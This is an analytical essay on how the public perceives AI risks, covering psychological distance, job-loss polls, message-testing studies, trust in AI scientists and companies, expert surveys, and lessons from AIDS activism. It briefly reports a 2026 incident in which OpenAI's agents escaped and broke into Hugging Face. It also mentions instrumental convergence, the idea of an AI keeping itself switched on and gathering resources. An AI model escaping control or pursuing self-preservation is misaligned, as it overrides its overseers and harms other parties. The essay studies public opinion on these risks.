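Psychological distance is how far away an event feels. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the main theory of it, say it depends on time, place, social closeness and likelihood. People know few details about a distant event, so they think of it in general terms. Someone moving house next year may think of "a fresh start", but the day before the move they think of boxes and a van. Abstract ideas give people less to picture and act on.

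The dimensions also affect each other, so an event that seems unlikely may also feel further off in time. People can still care about distant events, but according to the theory, they judge them more by their general values. This may be why many Americans agree that governments should prevent extinction from AI but few treat it as an urgent problem.

The evidence for this theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the published experiments and concluded that publication bias had led researchers to substantially overestimate the effects.

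### A cancer trial, a lost job and human extinction

The table applies both ideas to three subjects that a newspaper might cover.

| | Trial of a cancer drug | Job loss from AI | Human extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal relevance | High for patients and their families | High for people whose work AI could do | Total in principle, but few people feel it |
| Time | The drug may take years, but illness can come at any time | Possibly within a few years | Researchers disagree, from within a decade to never |
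| Place | A local hospital | The reader's workplace | Everywhere, so no particular place to picture |
| Social closeness | Often a relative or friend | The reader, a colleague or a child | Everyone the reader knows |
| Likelihood | Cancer is common | Uncertain, but people have lost jobs to machines before | Disputed, with no past cases |

People already know that extinction would affect them and everyone close to them, so a warning that stresses this gives them no new information. Extinction feels remote mainly because it seems unlikely, has no date and is hard to picture.

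Ron Theusch, the truck driver who used *Terminator* to describe AI out of control, thought of a highway he knows when he pictured losing his job. In AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, he describes "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on I-35.

### Harm to society and harm to oneself

More American workers now see AI as a threat to their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Gallup conducted the survey between 3 and 24 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped but before the September warnings.

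When Gallup first asked in 2017, 13% of U.S. workers feared losing their jobs to technology, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology*. Workers' fears of layoffs, shorter hours and lower pay hardly changed over the past year, so the rise in fear of technology doesn't seem to reflect a general worry about the economy. Among graduates, the share rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2026, close to the 29% for workers without degrees. The fear was more common among workers aged 18 to 44 (34%) than among those aged 45 and over (19%).

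Even so, far more people expect AI to cause job losses in general than expect to lose their own jobs. The next table runs from the most general question to the most personal and immediate ones. The Pew Research Center (2026) figure appears in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), the household figure in The State of AI's *The Fear Gap*, and the 18% figure in SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*.

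| Belief or worry | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country over 20 years | US adults, June 2026 | 71% |
| AI could put me or someone in my household out of work | US adults, June 2026 | 53% |
| Technology could soon make my job obsolete | US workers, August 2026 | 27% |
| My job is likely to go within five years because of AI or automation | US employees, early 2026 | 18% |
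| My job is very likely to go within five years because of new technology | US workers, most surveys from 2023 to early 2026 | 3–4% |

These surveys differ in wording and respondents, so the exact gaps mean little. A worker could also consistently believe every statement except the last two, because AI could destroy many jobs over 20 years while most people keep theirs for the next five.

Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* allows a fairer comparison because the same 1,001 voters answered all the questions in its April 2026 poll. Of these voters, 56% thought AI hurt job creation in the United States, but only 30% thought it hurt their own lives, and 43% said it made no difference to them. Much of the gap between 56% and 30% comes from the change of subject from jobs to life in general. When asked about "people's daily lives", which is closer to the personal question,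 38% saw harm, only eight points more than for their own lives.

People also see the benefits of science as going mostly to society rather than to themselves. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 65% of British adults agreed that science had made society more prosperous, but only 43% agreed that it had made them more prosperous. The gap for "research and innovation" was similar, at 60% and 41%. About a third (32%) of people struggling on their income felt that science had made them more prosperous, compared with 75% of science and engineering graduates.

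This 22-point gap probably understates how personal medicine feels, because "prosperity" suggests money, and someone whose life was saved by a drug might reasonably say science had not made them richer. But the result shows that a subject can be important to the country and still seem to have little to do with one's own life.

Using AI at work may make its dangers feel more personal. Gallup found that employees who used AI were more anxious about losing their jobs, except where managers had well-structured practices. SAN reports that 23% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI expected to lose their jobs, compared with 18% of all employees. But AI may have spread fastest in jobs that were already easier to automate, so using it may not have caused the fear.

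### How *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested its messages

The most direct test of which AI risks move people is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The researchers want the public to press governments for rules on AI, and they argue that warnings of extinction have not led people to do so.

In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), respondents placed AI low on a list of problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI. These answers suggested jobs and children as themes for a test of messages about AI, which also covered existential risk, inequality, mental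 health and weapons of mass destruction.

The team wrote three messages of similar length on each theme and tested all 18 on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

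Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-to-last in most groups of respondents, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test's main weakness is that it included only three messages about extinction, and one unusual message can change a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored better. The number of answers is a smaller concern, because each respondent saw 60 messages (15 × 4), so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 60 ÷ 18).

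The test also measured which messages people preferred, not what they did afterwards. People had to choose a most effective and a least effective message even if they would have signed a petition about all six themes, or about none. The scores therefore don't measure how many people a message about jobs would persuade to act, or whether anyone would take more interest in AI safety research.

The results for jobs need particular caution. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw losing it as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message can therefore do better than others in a survey without leading anyone to contact a politician.

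### Why jobs came first and extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist warnings of extinction. Reminders of death make people defensive. Most people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve very quickly. And people engage with information more and remember it better when they can relate it to their own experience, which nobody can do with an AI takeover.

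The scores fit the last explanation best. If reminders of death were the main obstacle, weapons of mass destruction should also have scored badly. The children theme should have too, since people in the focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. People seem able to face a frightening subject when they can picture the victim. This is only an inference from the ranking, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of the three mechanisms works this way for AI.

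Search data also suggest that personal stakes draw attention. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, apart from a rise when researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose steeply in August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news, as did searches for "AI regulation". People looked up a political response to a personal story, though one burst of searches can't show lasting interest.

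Personal stakes must include more than harm to oneself. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although most of them are retired and their children are grown. People without children ranked the children theme second. These two groups may have been thinking of grandchildren, nieces or neighbours, which would fit social closeness better than narrow self-interest.

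People can also engage with AI risk without feeling personally threatened by it. In the five-country survey, a group that Trippenbach and colleagues call "World Guardians" were almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations, even though they felt their own jobs were fairly safe. The researchers chose this group partly because it was concerned and politically active, so it doesn't represent the public.

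### Whether the ranking survived 2026

The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident gave people a concrete example of losing control of AI, with a known date, place and victim. If existential risk scored so badly because it seemed distant, a message about it should do better now.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that messages about AI risk still work best when they start with present problems, but that they can now include loss of control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in late July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to such messages. The story that worked with all four groups began with problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then moved to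 the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure how common a reaction is, and the summary doesn't show how the part about future catastrophe would have done alone.

The AP-NORC poll also suggests a smaller gap than before, since about as many adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control as to protecting workers. AP reports that only about half gave high importance to promoting innovation, so people distinguished between aims.

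Other results from 2026 are harder to explain by personal stakes. Marketplace reports that in the spring more Americans feared AI's effects on politics or the economy than feared not having enough money for the future, a much more personal worry. Fear of AI replacing people at work also ranked lower. People may fear harm to the country without thinking it worth a petition, so messages may not rank in the same order as fears.

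Even people who expect extinction from AI may prioritize other issues. In Jain's poll, taken shortly before the break-in, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but about 93% of that group (25% of all voters) did not place AI among their top two issues.

None of these surveys repeats the original test. Jobs and children probably remain the best opening subjects, since Engagious found that they also worked after the break-in. Existential risk is less certain to come last again, because people can now connect it to a real event.

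### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Weiss-Blatt and others argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data.

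The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Chance decided which of four groups each person joined:

- Existential risk: five headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophe from AI.
- Immediate risk: five about present harms.
- Benefits: five about what AI does well.
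- Control: no headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

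The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points.

One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses in the study, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

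The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40. This result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42 points. A simple average of the two estimates gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

Participants also rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact. They seem to have understood how bad extinction would be but doubted it would happen, which supports the idea that extinction feels psychologically distant in large part because it seems unlikely.

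The experiments can't show whether years of news about extinction would change people's concerns, since participants saw five headlines and answered immediately. They also measured ratings, and a person can raise one rating without lowering another, but newspapers, research funders and parliaments have fixed amounts of space, money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. Hoes similarly limits her conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

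### Speaking of near harms or of catastrophe

Critics who argue for speaking about AI's present harms appeal to evidence as well as attention. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that policy should follow sound research, and that too many AI publications came from companies or industry-funded academics. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

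*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk creates hype and investment, which then draw attention from those harms. They would have to show that the talk caused the investment, since ChatGPT's success may have caused both. They would also have to show that more investment leads people to neglect present harms, when it might instead make those harms more prominent.

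Others think the two kinds of concern support each other, a view summed up in the title of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. CBS News found in September 2026 that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. A general distrust of technology could produce the same pattern, so the poll doesn't show that worry about jobs leads to other worries. The harms themselves may also be linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that social and political damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse.

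Trippenbach and colleagues also want to prevent catastrophe, but they would start with concerns about jobs and children. They expect public anger about a particular harm to lead to broader rules. After the suicides linked to chatbots, for instance, a government might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became one environmental movement, though they admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

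This plan has a problem, given their own findings. Jobs scored highest, but the example with the clearest path to general safety rules concerns children. Someone who fears losing their job may ask for retraining, better unemployment pay or limits on replacing workers. The first two would do nothing to keep an AI system under human control, and the limits would help only if they also slowed the development of dangerous systems.

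A message about extinction reaches fewer people, but those it persuades know which danger they want governments to prevent. Starting with more immediate harms makes sense if any public pressure leads governments to take general powers over AI companies. If governments respond only to the specific complaint, campaigners will eventually have to explain loss of control, even if that message tests poorly. A movement that includes people worried about either kind of harm could also split over a proposal to halt AI development, since a halt might reduce the danger of losing control but cause a recession that puts people out of work.

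## Which scientists, companies and campaigners people believe

Most people can't check whether an AI system might escape human control, so they have to decide whom to believe about it. In Britain, 87% of people trust university scientists to follow the rules that apply to them. In the United States, 24% have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, whose warnings about AI have been widely reported.

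### How people judge a claim they cannot check

People who hear about a scientific finding rarely receive the data or code that another researcher would use to test it. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* explains that they have to trust the methods, people or institutions behind it.

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students identical articles but named different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students changed their opinions more often when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source.

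People judge a source partly by its competence and honesty, and partly by what it stands to gain. A mechanic who tells a driver that her brakes are worn out probably knows about brakes, but he also profits from replacing them. The driver learns more from a second mechanic who says the same but won't be doing the repair.

AI scientists do worse on trustworthiness than on competence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel to compare American adults' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

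| Quality | AI scientists, February 2025 | Scientists in general, February 2025 | Climate scientists, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists scored 0.26 points lower than scientists in general on competence and 0.59 points lower on trustworthiness. Their overall ratings did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans were using AI. However, some respondents may have taken "AI scientists" to mean university researchers, and others the heads of technology companies.

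AI scientists' one advantage was that politics affected their ratings less. In 2025, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with a gap of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. This may have changed, because by September 2026 Democrats and Republicans differed widely on how serious AI's risks were.

People also doubt scientists' motives in other fields. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew report in which only 23% of Americans thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

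### Trust by employer

The British public's trust in scientists depends heavily on who employs them. In its 2025 survey, Ipsos asked people how much they trusted scientists to follow the rules and regulations that apply to them.

| Employer | Trust a great deal or a fair amount |
|---|---|
| Universities | 87% |
| Charities | 84% |
| Environmental groups | 77% |
| Government | 69% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 60% |
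| Other private companies | 48% |

Trust in scientists at private companies had fallen by nine points since 2019, and trust in government scientists by seven. Concern about funding seems to be part of the reason, since 65% agreed that funders' interests often put scientists' independence at risk.

The question measures something narrower than whether people believe scientists, because a company scientist can obey every regulation and still publish only the results that suit the company. Obeying regulations is also less reassuring in a field such as AI, where governments have made few of them.

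Pharmaceutical companies scored 12 points higher than other private companies, perhaps because people know that regulators check new drugs. In the same survey, people who felt at least slightly informed about vaccination were overwhelmingly positive about it. Many of them therefore probably accept vaccines without much trust in company scientists, and may trust doctors and regulators instead.

Americans seem to want similar checks on AI. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45% answered not at all, 29% "not so much", 21% some and 3% a lot.

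The 24% with some or a lot of trust is half the British figure for scientists at private companies, but the surveys took place in different countries more than a year apart, and people may trust a company's scientists more than its chief executive. Neither survey asked about AI safety researchers, who work for universities, charities, governments and AI companies. If the British pattern applies to them, people trust safety researchers at universities much more than those at companies.

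### When a company warns about its own product

Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, whereas the heads of several leading AI companies have signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, even as they continue to develop it.

An AI company's warning that its own technology is dangerous may be an admission against interest, a statement that could harm the speaker. The warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, so the company would seem to have little reason to give it unless it believed the danger was real. Courts apply similar reasoning when they accept some second-hand statements as evidence because the speaker had so much to lose by making them.

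Critics such as Bode see AI companies' warnings about their own systems as self-promotion. On this view, a system that could threaten humanity must be very powerful, which attracts investors. Strict rules could also burden smaller rivals more than a large company with many lawyers. The warning therefore does the company little harm, and it also makes the company look responsible.

Experiments support the general principle behind the first interpretation. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students arguments from either a criminal or a prosecutor about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded few students when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In mock trials that Kipling Williams and colleagues reported in 1993, jurors were less likely to convict a defendant whose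 own lawyer revealed damaging facts before the prosecution could.

These results apply to AI companies only if listeners think the warning harms the company that gives it. A criminal clearly loses from stronger courts, but people may disagree about whether an AI company loses by warning of extinction. Withholding a finished model, as OpenAI reportedly did in September 2026, should be more convincing because the company gives up sales.

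Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines varied the kind of risk but not the person giving the warning, so they don't show whom people believe. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a newer experiment that varied the source. In April 2026, Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults an imitation social media post about an AI risk, randomly attributed to an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Participants rated the post's credibility, and Zhang measured their trust in AI and in science before and after they read it. The description of the data gives no results.

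Even a clear difference in how much people believe companies and scientists would not explain why they believe one more. To test whether a company's warning is more convincing when the company appears to give up income, a researcher could show everyone the same warning and tell a random half that the company had also cancelled a profitable product. If the warning persuaded that half more, the apparent loss of income would be the likely reason.

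Polls show that people can share a company's concern without trusting its leaders. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's threat to human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have held both views.

Some people may be concerned about AI because they distrust the companies developing it. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet* compares the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted". The column is opinion and doesn't test the idea, but it describes another possible response to a company's warning, which is to believe the warning and think less of the company.

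### The gateway belief model

People who don't trust one expert may still be persuaded by the agreement of many. According to the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed from research on climate change, a message about expert agreement works in steps:

1. Someone learns that nearly all experts agree, for example that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming.
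2. Their estimate of how many experts agree rises.
3. They become more likely to accept the claim themselves and to worry about it.
4. Their belief and worry make them more willing to support action.

A Czech experiment tested the idea by measuring whether people got vaccinated against COVID-19. In 2021, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed about 9,650 doctors and found that roughly 90% trusted the vaccines. The public most often guessed 50%. The researchers told the true figure to a randomly chosen part of a sample of 2,101 people and followed the whole sample for nine months. The vaccination rate was about four percentage points higher among those told the figure, and the difference lasted.

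A four-point gain from one piece of information is useful, but most people's decisions did not change. The last step of the model also doesn't always happen. In a 2024 study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues found that messages about the consensus on climate change corrected people's estimates and slightly increased belief and worry, but did not increase support for public action.

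Researchers have started to test consensus messages about AI, but mainly messages about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which such messages indirectly increased support for AI research. People who saw them thought more scientists agreed, which made them more favourable and more hopeful. A message about danger might work differently, since it would have to persuade people through worry instead of hope.

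### How far AI researchers agree about extreme risk

A truthful consensus message about existential risk from AI would be hard to write, because AI researchers agree less about it than doctors did about vaccines. Expert survey results also depend on the question asked.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a larger group between 20 June and 22 July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered and can then revise their own.

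| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2,778 AI researchers | Chance of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median of 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing that worried them most about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 111 AI experts | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
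| MIT | 272 experts on AI and its risks | Chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years | At least 10% for 18 risks |

The 5% is a probability, while the 3% is a share of researchers. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which they can already see. Similarly, many people in public polls say they are concerned about AI, but few name it as their top concern.

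O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure (3.4% before rounding) as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to speculative risks. It shows that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry, but not how many take it seriously, because each person was asked for only one worry. The figure also depends on the categories. Alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Including them would bring the total to at most 8.4%, since one answer could belong to several categories.

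Criticism of the AI Impacts survey has some force. Critics argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. However, the median estimate was 5% among researchers in both universities and industry, so working for a company does not seem to have affected the typical estimate. Researchers who had thought more about the question gave a higher median estimate of 9%.

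*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Only 21% of all the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would help an AI system with almost any goal. Learning the arguments for AI risk may make experts more concerned, or experts who are already concerned may be more likely to read those arguments.

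The MIT result is easy to misread because its definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes damage of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The experts also assumed that governments and companies would take no additional measures against the risks. Even with practical and affordable measures, they put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for each of the 24 risks, but this is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

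Experts can also reassure the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that experts saw lower risks and greater benefits in AI than the public did. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. The two groups agreed more about specific harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime among their main concerns.

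Only about 5% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, and both large surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, so agreement may have grown since. For now, an accurate message might be that many AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously but disagree widely about how likely it is, though this is much less memorable than the 97% figure.

An open letter with hundreds of expert signatures shows that concern about AI risk is respectable, but it doesn't show what share of experts would have refused to sign.

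### Scientists and authors as campaigners

The evidence from climate science is fairly reassuring for the many researchers who fear that campaigning will damage their credibility. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites research in which scientists could argue for widely accepted policies, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility with the public. More divisive proposals carried a greater risk. In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, a fictional climate scientist lost credibility when he called for more nuclear power plants.

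If AI is similar, a researcher risks little by calling for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support. Calling for a stop to development is riskier, because only 30% in the same poll wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that campaigners can change people's views in person. In March 2026, people at Harvard University attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among the 89 who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

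People with little prior familiarity with the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and was unusually worried beforehand, so a typical audience might react differently. The second survey also came straight after the event, when the arguments were fresh.

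### Donors, volunteers and protesters

Medical research gives non-experts more ways to take part than AI safety does. They can donate money, run a sponsored race, join a patient group or volunteer for a trial. Cancer Research UK, the largest British cancer charity, takes in roughly £700 million a year, much of it from public donations and gifts in wills. AI safety organisations have depended much more on a few wealthy donors, above all Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

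Even in medicine, most people who value research do not take part in it. UK Biobank, a long-term study of the causes of disease, sent out about 9.2 million invitations, and about 500,000 people, or around one in 18, joined between 2006 and 2010. They gave blood samples, answered questions and let researchers follow their medical records.

Members of the public can occasionally help test AI systems. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, about 2,200 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. But AI safety researchers do not regularly need large numbers of volunteers, so people who want to help usually have to campaign or donate.

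More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and more than 100,000 signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Protests have been much smaller. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a protest by the campaign group PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, which may have drawn in more people. Signing a statement takes a minute, so it shows less commitment than volunteering for a medical study, which can follow participants for decades.

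### How AIDS activists changed medical research

Patient groups have sometimes changed how researchers work. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how AIDS activists in the United States did this in the late 1980s, though few of them had scientific training.

Early trials of AIDS drugs gave some patients a dummy pill and barred them from taking certain other medicines. Many activists thought it wrong to ask this of people who were dying. Some patients shared their pills so that everyone got at least part of a dose, or secretly took other drugs. Both practices made the results less reliable.

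Members of ACT UP, a group founded in New York in 1987, demonstrated outside government agencies, and some taught themselves enough virology and statistics to debate with researchers. According to Epstein, they gained credibility by learning the language of medicine, establishing themselves as the voice of patients, and taking sides in disputes that already divided scientists. They also combined moral and scientific arguments, pointing out that strict trial rules were cruel and produced poor data because desperate patients would break them.

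In 1989, Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS researcher, backed a "parallel track" that would let patients who couldn't join a trial take a promising drug. Activists later won seats on the committees that planned government-funded trials, and researchers opened trials to a wider range of patients. But faster access to drugs could make it harder to find out whether they worked, and activists who became experts sometimes grew apart from those who had not.

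AI campaigners can learn the science and take sides in existing disputes, but they lack some of the AIDS activists' power. Researchers needed patients to test drugs, whereas an AI company can train a model without any campaign group's cooperation. Its own staff and customers have more influence because it needs their work and money. AIDS activists and researchers also both wanted treatments quickly, while campaigners for a pause are asking companies to stop their main business.

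It is also less clear whom AI campaigners represent. ACT UP could speak for people who were already ill with AIDS, but nobody has yet suffered a permanent loss of control over AI. Bereaved parents have a clearer claim to be heard on harms that have already happened. In September 2025, the mother of Sewell Setzer and the father of Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, testified before a US Senate subcommittee.
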